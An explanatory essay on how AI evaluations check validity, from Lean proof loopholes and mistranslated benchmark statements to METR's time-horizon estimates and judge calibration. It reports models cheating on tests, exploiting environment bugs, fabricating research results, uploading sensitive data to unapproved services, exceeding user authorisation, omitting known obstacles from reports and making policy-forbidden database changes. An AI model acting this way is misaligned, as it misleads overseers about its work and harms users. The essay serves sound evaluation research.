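Someone writing a long Lean proof can put `sorry` in place of a missing part and fill it in later. Lean's editor warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but still shows the usual tick marks if the `sorry` is in an earlier theorem that the proof relies on.

A user can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If someone declared 0 = 1 as an axiom, the kernel would accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from 0 = 1.

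The official manual, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel acceptance in the editor | detects gaps in this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | the imported files, their axioms and the statement |
| `#print axioms` | lists every axiom used, including hidden uses of `sorry` | that the imported files are honest, and the statement |
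| `lean4checker` | replays the stored proofs, which exposes theorems added without a check | that no one has skilfully tampered with the files or the meaning of the statement |
| `comparator` | compares the statement with a trusted copy and checks the proof outside the reach of its code | the trusted copy, the isolated environment and the checkers |

Lean's logic relies on three standard axioms, and `#print axioms` should list no others. An extra axiom isn't always a sign of cheating. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) pointed out that CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, uses axioms in some of its problem statements. He also advised against building an automatic checker on `#print axioms`, because the command is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

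The manual recommends `comparator` for high-risk cases, and it lists unreviewed AI-generated proofs among those that may mislead. The evaluator writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment. According to the tool's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a theorem that passes has the same statement as the trusted file, uses only axioms the evaluator permitted, and is accepted by the kernel. These checks don't help if the evaluator wrote the wrong statement in the trusted file.

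### When the formal statement means something else

Suppose an exercise asks students to show that if x² = −1, then x⁴ = 1. This makes sense for complex numbers. But a translator who declares x to be a real number has introduced an impossible assumption, because no real number has a negative square. Lean would accept a proof that x⁴ = 1, and it would also accept a proof of this:

```lean
theorem fourth_power (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = -1) : x ^ 4 = 7
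```

The proof starts from a library theorem that x² is at least 0. Together with h, this gives −1 ≥ 0, which is a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction because a proof by cases has to cover every way its assumption could be true, and a contradiction cannot be true, so there are no cases to cover.

The theorem is valid but applies to no number. Listing the axioms would not reveal the problem, because h is an assumption of the theorem, not an axiom. An evaluator can use a prover to look for a contradiction in the assumptions alone, although a failed attempt proves little. Finding one example that satisfies all the assumptions is better, because it shows that they don't conflict.

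Definitions can also mislead a reader. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so Lean's designers had to choose a value for 2 − 3, and they chose 0. The claim that n² − 4n + 3 ≥ 0 for every natural number n is false in ordinary arithmetic, because n = 2 gives 4 − 8 + 3 = −1. But if a translator declares n as a natural number in Lean, 4 − 8 becomes 0 and the total is 3. The claim is then trivially true, since no natural number is less than 0.

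In Lean, division by zero returns 0. In ordinary mathematics, 1/x = 0 has no solution, but in Lean x = 0 solves it. A model asked to prove that no solution exists would fail, unless whoever translated the problem into Lean had added the assumption that x is not 0. The convention doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because rules such as (a/b) × b = a apply only when b is not 0.

A model would get credit for proving a false claim in the subtraction example and no credit for a true claim in the division example.

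### How often statements are mistranslated

The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 problems from competitions and textbooks, each written in words and in Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all of them by hand and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen had been impossible to prove, for reasons such as a missing bracket or the wrong library function. The researchers classed another 81 as oversimplified.

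These errors raised some scores and lowered others. Goedel-V2, the best of the five provers tested, proved 73 of the 81 simplified statements, but only 55 after the researchers restored their difficulty. It also proved nine of the 16 statements that had been unprovable. Overall, its score on the test half of the benchmark fell from 82.0% to 74.2%.

Ospanov and colleagues then started with the problems stated in words, as a contestant would. One model translated each problem into Lean, human experts kept a translation only if it matched the benchmark's wording, and Goedel-V2 tried to prove it. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. More than a third of those proofs were for excessively simplified problems, and the score fell to 49.2% without them. After the researchers restored the original competitions' wording, the score was 65.6% with such proofs and 61.5% without them. Most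 of the gap therefore probably came from faults in the benchmark's wording.

Developers often use a language model to judge whether a translation is faithful. For a translator called Herald, with up to 128 attempts per problem, the automated judge put accuracy on the test problems at 97.5%, while human experts put it at 62.7%. The experts looked only at the first translation that Lean could read. If the judge could choose among all 128, it had many more chances to find a faithful translation or wrongly approve an unfaithful one. With one attempt per problem, the judge was too strict. It put the accuracy of another translator, Kimina, at 58.6%, while human experts put it at 88.1%.

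Human labels can also be wrong. *Fyan* (2026) compares two automated judges on 300 pairs of informal and Lean statements from miniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The simple judge reads both statements, and the new one, developed for the study, matches them part by part. They disagreed on 67 pairs. Under the original expert labels, the simple judge was right on 45 of these and the new one on 22. Under the corrected labels, the new judge was right on 43 and the simple one on 24. The correction must have changed at least 21 of the 300 labels, enough to reverse the ranking. The corrected labels favour the study's own tool, so an independent relabelling would make the result more convincing.

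Large formalisation projects have had mixed results. Quanta Magazine reports that experts found many errors in a Meta paper from May 2026 that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks. By November, independent experts were satisfied with several large formalisations by the start-up Axiom Math. One covered the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. The company said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing this work.

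### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for many of them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

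Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. The two figures are compatible if most formalised families have one verified manuscript, since 162 is about 44% of the 372 families.

Under a gate that required a Lean proof, the model would have received credit for about 156 of the 4,000 problems, or 4%, instead of the 9% for which OpenAI published results. Such a gate treats an unfinished check as a failed one, although a missing Lean proof isn't evidence of an error. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more formalisations as it obtains them.

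OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that credits experts with finding the error. Other results could fail in the same way. Leech and colleagues note that a claimed solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the release.

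Four days after the release, reportedly no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match is easier for some results than for others. One manuscript claims a major advance on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, so a specialist can read it and understand the claim. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the proof check.

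Reading the rest will take much longer. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that lack Lean proofs.

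### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

A Lean proof of a theorem does not guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct, much as a correct final answer does not guarantee sound working. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and so verified the theorem but not the argument they had supplied.

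The researchers found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

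If an evaluator only wants to know whether the model solved the problem, a second proof is harmless as long as the Lean theorem is the right one, which somebody has to check first. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code, inspected its axioms and confirmed that its statements matched the official prize problem. A mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper needs more than these checks, because the Lean code may not contain that lemma in the form the paper gives.

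## Should software and agent tests credit success that breaks the rules?

Software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to write down, unlike a Lean proof, which covers every case of its theorem. Suppose a booking program rejects the date 29 February and an agent has to fix it. If the tests try only 2024 and 2028, a patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass, even though 2100 has no 29 February. A patch that also copied customers' details to another server would still pass unless a test checked for that.

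Some agent benchmarks score work by running tests of this kind. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, then writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that should start passing once the problem is fixed, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Other benchmarks inspect the final state, for instance by comparing a customer database with the one that correct handling would have produced. Neither method checks how the agent got its result.

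### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's skill at software tasks as a "50% time horizon", the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures how hard the task is. An agent usually finishes much faster.

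To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half.

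METR scores runs automatically but also looks for cheating, which it defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then check. METR normally uses this review as a gate, counting a confirmed case as a failure even if the automatic scorer accepted the result.

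When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Counting those 14 as failures moderately lowered the estimated time horizon, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR's conclusions about risk would have been the same with either figure.

Seven months later, the choice decided the result. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

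| Treatment of cheating runs | What it measures | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | success within the rules, among all runs | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | success among the runs without cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | success by any means | over 270 hours | not given |

The shape of the curve helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which gives a β of about 0.8. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve fell at the same rate, a horizon of 11.3 hours would mean success on about 43% of 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours would mean success on about 91%. Roughly doubling the success rate on long tasks therefore multiplies the horizon by 24. There is also little data at the long end of the curve. When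 METR (2026) introduced the current version of its task suite, the suite had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, so six runs of each come to fewer than 200.

Discarding the cheating runs introduces its own bias. Suppose the model cheats successfully in four of its six runs on a task, solves the task honestly once and fails honestly once. In the notation used earlier, its success rate is E[CV] = 1/6 if cheating counts as failure, E[C] = 5/6 if it counts as success and E[CV]/E[V] = 1/2 if the evaluator discards the cheating runs.

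The last figure is a fair estimate of the model's ability only if it would have solved the task in the discarded runs as often as in the others. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have failed more of them, so discarding them makes it look too capable, while a model that takes shortcuts it doesn't need would look less capable than it is. If the model cheats in all six runs, no data remain for that task. This happened to METR on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the confidence interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

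The other two treatments make extreme assumptions about whether the model could have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting every cheating run as a failure assumes it could have solved none of them, and counting every one as a success assumes it could have solved them all. If the reviewers found all the cheating, the horizon for honest work lies between the two estimates. A range from 11 to more than 270 hours is too wide to be of much use, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

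METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions. Later, in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

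### What does a rule-breaking success show?

An evaluator gives a model a test task to learn how it would do on similar work. If the model succeeds by exploiting a bug in the test environment, its success is weak evidence of how it would do where that bug is absent. If the evaluator fixed the bug, the score would fall even though the model had not changed. METR made some repairs of this kind when it revised its task suite in January 2026, changing or removing tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to exploit.

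One could reply that finding and exploiting a fault takes skill, and that a model willing to do so in a test may do so at work. There is some evidence for the second point. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's estimate that in about one in 400 coding tasks from its employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributed this to overeagerness to complete the task and to reading users' instructions too permissively. An evaluator who simply discarded the cheating runs would lose a warning about this behaviour.

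But the 270-hour figure is a poor measure of the skill involved. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to solve it properly. If a proper solution takes 16 hours but a skilled person could find and exploit the bug in 20 minutes, a model that exploits the bug gets credit for a 16-hour task. Measuring how well a model finds and exploits faults requires a test that assigns that work and records how long humans take to do it.

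A manager deciding whether to delegate a project to a model needs the gated score, because she can't use work that breaks the rules. She also needs the cheating rate, which the gated score doesn't show. A model that fails half the time without cheating could have the same gated score as one that cheats half the time, but the second needs much closer supervision.

METR believes that a model's cheating rate also depends on the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the task. If the instructions do not cover looking up an existing solution, an agent that does so has broken no stated rule, like the model that searched for the six primes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disqualified only the runs it considered unambiguous cheating. An evaluator can also state the rules in the task and run it again to see how much of the cheating came from unclear instructions.

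Developers can also train models to behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The drop is large, but OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself. A model can also improve on one kind of misconduct while getting worse on another. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI found its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

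### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

An agent can follow every rule and still produce work that nobody wants to use. Maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed patch and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. They look for bugs the tests missed, damage to other parts of the program, and code that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

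In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

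The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches. METR used this figure to adjust for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of problems received an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

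Dividing by 68% is correct if maintainers accept good patches 68% of the time and never accept bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted score is too high and the real gap is larger. The study also favoured the models because METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to expect the new tests they would normally require.

The comparison was harder on the models in one important respect, because each had a single attempt, while a human developer whose patch is rejected usually reads the comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suspects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. Scores under maintainer review rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but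 this difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

Whether a benchmark should deny credit for a patch that the maintainer rejected depends on why it was rejected. Some rejected patches passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code, so denying them credit would correct the score. Others worked but were verbose or badly styled, which a developer could often fix in a few minutes. Much of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that failed only on code quality. This progress is visible because METR recorded the reasons for rejection separately, and a single pass-or-fail verdict from the maintainer would have hidden it.

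Human review is also too slow and expensive to run on every new model, so benchmarks rely on tests. That reliance affects the choice of tasks as well as the scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements. He concludes that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The maintainer study doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since the models' scores rose under human review too. But it does show that a score of 60% on the tests doesn't mean a project could use 60% of the patches.

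### Code that works but is insecure

Ordinary tests can easily miss security faults because they check what a program does when used as intended. Suppose an agent writes the search page for an online shop, and the page inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A test that searches for "lamp" gets a list of lamps and passes. But a visitor who types part of a database command may be able to read other customers' orders. To detect this fault, the evaluator has to attempt the attack and check whether it succeeds.

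A benchmark can then count a program as successful only if it passes both the functional and security tests. Reporting the two rates separately would be especially misleading here, because a program that does nothing resists most attacks. If many of the secure programs are secure only because they are broken, the joint score will be near the lower bound given earlier. A developer who saw only the security rate could improve it by making the agent's programs do less.

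A pass also covers only the attacks the evaluator tried, just as a functional test covers only the inputs someone chose. The joint score therefore probably overstates how many programs are safe to use.

### Agents that complete a task against company policy

A customer-service agent's rules are usually in a policy document. An airline's policy may, for example, forbid refunds on its cheapest tickets or require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking. If the agent skips the identity check but the customer is genuine, the database still ends up as it should, so a benchmark that inspects only the final state gives full credit.

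*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline section of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. In that study, Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8 to 17% of the agents' database changes violated the policy even though the final state was correct.

Im's own study, published in November 2026, compares ways of detecting such failures. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled 90 airline and retail tasks under several conditions, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Im scored every conversation in these ways:

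- Native scoring is the benchmark's own method. It compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the agent's actions without the answer key. Im ran it both with and without the policy document.
- A simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

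Without the policy, the model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, so a company that tested only for consistency would have found it excellent. But the judge agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that native scoring failed, which happened in 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed.

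To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand, without seeing the automatic scores or the answer key. In 11 of these conversations, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that could not be cancelled. In another 55, it had done everything correctly. Im then gave the full conversations to the original judge and to stronger ones:

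| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The weaker judges accepted almost every forbidden change, even when they were given the policy. The conversations often ended politely, which may have led the judges to accept them. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

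The simple rule was almost certain to catch all 11 changes, because Im counted a change only if human labelers had marked it wrong and the answer key contained no change, and the rule flags every change that is not in the answer key. A fairer test is the wider set of 53 conversations in which, according to the human labels, the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, including by not making a change it should have made. The rule caught 24 of these, native scoring caught 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. In most of the cases that the rule missed, the task called for a change but the agent made it incorrectly or at the wrong time.

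None of the methods could reliably judge whether the agent had complied with the policy as a whole. When Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, each of the four original methods agreed with the human labels on 60 to 67% of conversations, while calling every conversation compliant would have scored 69%. The two human labellers, one of whom was Im, also found this hard. They agreed on 65% of conversations at first and on 74% after meeting to clarify the criteria. A gate based on overall policy compliance would therefore have an unreliable V, but a gate for specific forbidden changes looks feasible if someone specifies in advance which requests call for a change.

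### Checks made before an action takes effect

All these methods score a conversation after it has ended, when the reservation is already gone. Im also tested three safeguards that act before the agent changes the database. (Im calls them "gates", but they control what the agent does and don't affect how its work is scored.) In the first, a second model checks each proposed change against the policy, but the system only records its objections. The next sends the objection back to the agent, which can revise its proposal up to twice. If the change still fails the check, the strictest safeguard also blocks it and ends the conversation.

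Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). All but two of these were in the airline tasks, many of which invite the agent to break a rule. Im compared the conversations without safeguards with those under the strictest condition, using eight statistical tests, one for each combination of task type, agent model and outcome. None showed a significant effect after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a researcher runs several tests, because some will look significant by chance.

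The most notable result was that the safeguards seemed to make outcomes worse in the retail tasks with GPT-4.1. Seventeen conversations that had gone right without safeguards went wrong with them, and only four changed in the other direction. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was 0.030 for that test alone, but 0.240 after the correction for multiple tests. In the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the safeguards seemed to help. Eleven forbidden changes occurred only without them and four only with them, but that difference was not significant even before the correction.

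Im traced two of the retail failures to information missing from the checking model's input. To keep that input short, the software cut every message after 800 characters. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status. In the other, the software had dropped the early messages in which the customer proved her identity, and the agent eventually gave up. Of the messages from the retail database, 59% exceeded the limit, compared with 28% for the airline.

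Im reported the results without fixing this fault and rerunning the experiment. These safeguards did not measurably reduce forbidden changes, but a checking model that could read the whole conversation might have done better.

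## How is a validity check built and calibrated?

A validity check can itself make mistakes, as Im's checking model did, and a reader cannot interpret a gated score without knowing how often the check is wrong.

A designer first states the constraint and picks a test that doesn't depend on the accuracy metric. She sets the test's limits using examples known to be sound, then measures false rejections and false acceptances on new cases. She also has to decide in advance what to do when a system returns nothing the test can parse.

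### Stating the constraint and choosing a test

A constraint should be specific enough that two people who apply it will usually agree. A minimum distance between two atoms easily meets this standard, but "the reasoning is sound" does not. Ren and colleagues gave their experts written guidelines on solution hacking, but the experts still marked some cases as borderline. The researchers then compared an early model judge with the experts and wrote a rule for each recurring disagreement. For example, a model that openly admits to skipping a required step has still skipped it, and an honest error does not count as a fabrication.

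The test also has to measure something other than accuracy. If a judge decides whether a derivation is sound by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, its verdict will match the answer key almost every time, and the gated score will nearly equal the accuracy. Ren and colleagues hid the answer key from their judges, which helps, but a strong model can often work out the answer itself.

If the test is a predictive model, the outputs also have to resemble its training data. In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) tested MAGI, an agent that designs drug molecules and scores them with models of properties such as solubility. They replayed nine past projects from three drug companies. In one project that missed its goal, the target solubility was outside the range of the solubility model's training data, so the model was extrapolating. The reported successes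 are predictions, because nobody made the molecules.

### Setting limits on sound examples

To set a limit, the designer runs the test on sound examples and adjusts the limit until nearly all of them pass. PoseBusters did this with crystal structures. The error rate on those examples will look too low, so the designer needs separate examples to measure it. Ren and colleagues had 300 solutions with expert labels, used 180 to adjust their judges' instructions, and held back the other 120, which they used only once. The judges agreed with the experts on 75.7% of the first group and 75.0% of the second, so the adjusted instructions worked about as well on solutions that had not been used to adjust them.

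False rejections add up when an output must pass many tests. If each of 20 tests wrongly rejects 1% of sound outputs, and their mistakes are independent, the share that fails at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If 20 tests each wrongly reject 1% of valid outputs, together they reject 1% when they all reject the same outputs and 20% when no two reject the same one. False alarms also accumulate when a judge checks a derivation step by step. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the judge would reject 18% of sound derivations with 20 steps and 33% of those with 40, which penalises models for writing out their work in full.

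To keep the suite's false rejection rate at 1%, each of the 20 tests could wrongly reject only about 0.05% of sound outputs, assuming their mistakes are independent. If n sound examples all pass a test, a designer can be 95% confident that its false rejection rate is below about 3/n, so she would need 6,000 examples for each test to confirm a rate of 0.05%. It is much easier to run the whole suite on sound examples and count those that fail any test. If 300 examples all pass, the suite's false rejection rate is probably below 1%.

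### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true share of faulty outputs. Call this share p. Let s be the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags and f the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

q = sp + f(1 − p)

of all outputs, and solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Ren and colleagues' panel of judges caught 63 of the 103 hacks that experts had identified, so s = 0.612. It wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, so f = 0.168. Over the whole study it flagged 33.2% of solutions, which implies a true hack rate of about 37%. This estimate is rough because 190 solutions are too few to determine f precisely. Any value of f from 0.11 to 0.22 is plausible, which would put the true rate between about 28% and 44%.

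Whether the panel's reported hack rate is too low or too high depends on how common hacks are. The researchers conclude that all their hack rates are lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions, but that balance would change in a sample with fewer hacks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 solutions are hacks. With the same error rates, the panel would catch 61 of them and wrongly flag 151 of the 900 clean solutions. It would report a hack rate of 21%, more than twice the true rate. If s is the share of hacks the panel catches and f is the share of clean solutions it wrongly flags, the reported rate is below the true rate only when the reported rate exceeds f/(1 − s + f), or about 30%. Seven of the 11 models had reported rates lower than that.

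| Solutions | Share flagged | True rate implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 48% |
| All models | 33.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 12% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.3% | −10% |
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% | −33% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the panel's error rates cannot have been the same in every row. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to the textbook problems in total. If most of those solutions were sound, it wrongly flagged at most about 2% of them, compared with 17% of the clean solutions to hard problems. Sound answers are presumably easier to recognise when the question is easy.

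The error rates may not fit the other models either, for two reasons with opposite effects. The researchers included 107 solutions that an earlier judge had flagged among the 300, so that the experts would see enough hacks. The clean solutions in this sample therefore probably looked more suspicious than usual, which would make f too high. However, all 300 solutions came from the three models that also served as judges, and a solution from one of them counted as hacked only if both other judges agreed. The panel was stricter with the other eight models, so it would have flagged more of their solutions, both hacked and clean.

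Ren and colleagues also made a separate correction that avoids the problem with the sample. Experts confirmed hacks in 62.6% of the solutions the earlier judge had flagged and found them in 20.7% of those it had passed. These percentages don't depend on how many flagged solutions the researchers chose to include. Using them, the researchers raised the estimated hack rate for the three models from about 31% to 37% in mathematics and from about 13% to 22% in physics.

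This better supports the lower-bound claim, but only for those three models on hard problems. The method assumes that about a fifth of the solutions the judge passes are hacks, so it would give a hack rate of at least 20% on the textbook problems even if the judge had flagged nothing. The claim remains unproven for the other eight models. Experts could test it by labeling a random sample of each model's solutions.

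### Why a right answer misleads a judge

A gate changes the score only for accurate outputs, because inaccurate ones get no credit anyway. The designer therefore needs to know how well the judge detects faults in solutions with the right answer, which are the hardest solutions to judge.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a dataset of math solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. They started with correct solutions to school and competition problems and introduced one of four faults without changing the answer: removing a necessary fact from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a language model write a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as correct.

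All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that had a wrong answer. Of the flawed solutions that had the right answer, o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%.

In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution gives the answer as 20 trucks, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with an equation that was not in the solution.

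The researchers suspected that models solve the problem themselves and then look for the same answer in the solution. To test this, they took flawed solutions that four smaller, open models had accepted and added 1 to the correct final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models now rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. Those rejections were correct, but the reasoning had been just as bad before the change. In a second experiment, the researchers left the right answer in the text and replaced only the model's internal representation of it with that of the wrong answer. This reversed more than half of the verdicts in every model, which is strong evidence that the answer influences how these models judge the reasoning.

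Part of the failure may come from a disagreement about standards. The models caught most circular arguments, but all of them did poorly on solutions with a missing step, and many did on shuffled ones. A lenient teacher might also give full marks to a solution that leaves out a step she can easily fill in. The instructions told the models to treat such gaps as flaws and gave examples, but the 195 people who took a similar test were also close to chance on missing steps.

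Overall, these people caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, more than most of the models did. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them.

These results make it risky to calibrate a judge on a mixture of right and wrong answers. Suppose 100 solutions have the right answer but 50 of them are flawed, roughly the proportion Guo and colleagues found in olympiad solutions. A designer who tested GPT-5 only on solutions with wrong answers would expect it to miss one or two of the 50 flawed solutions. At the rate in VAIR, it would miss about 24. The designer would also need real examples from the system being tested, because artificial faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

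### How well do models grade proofs?

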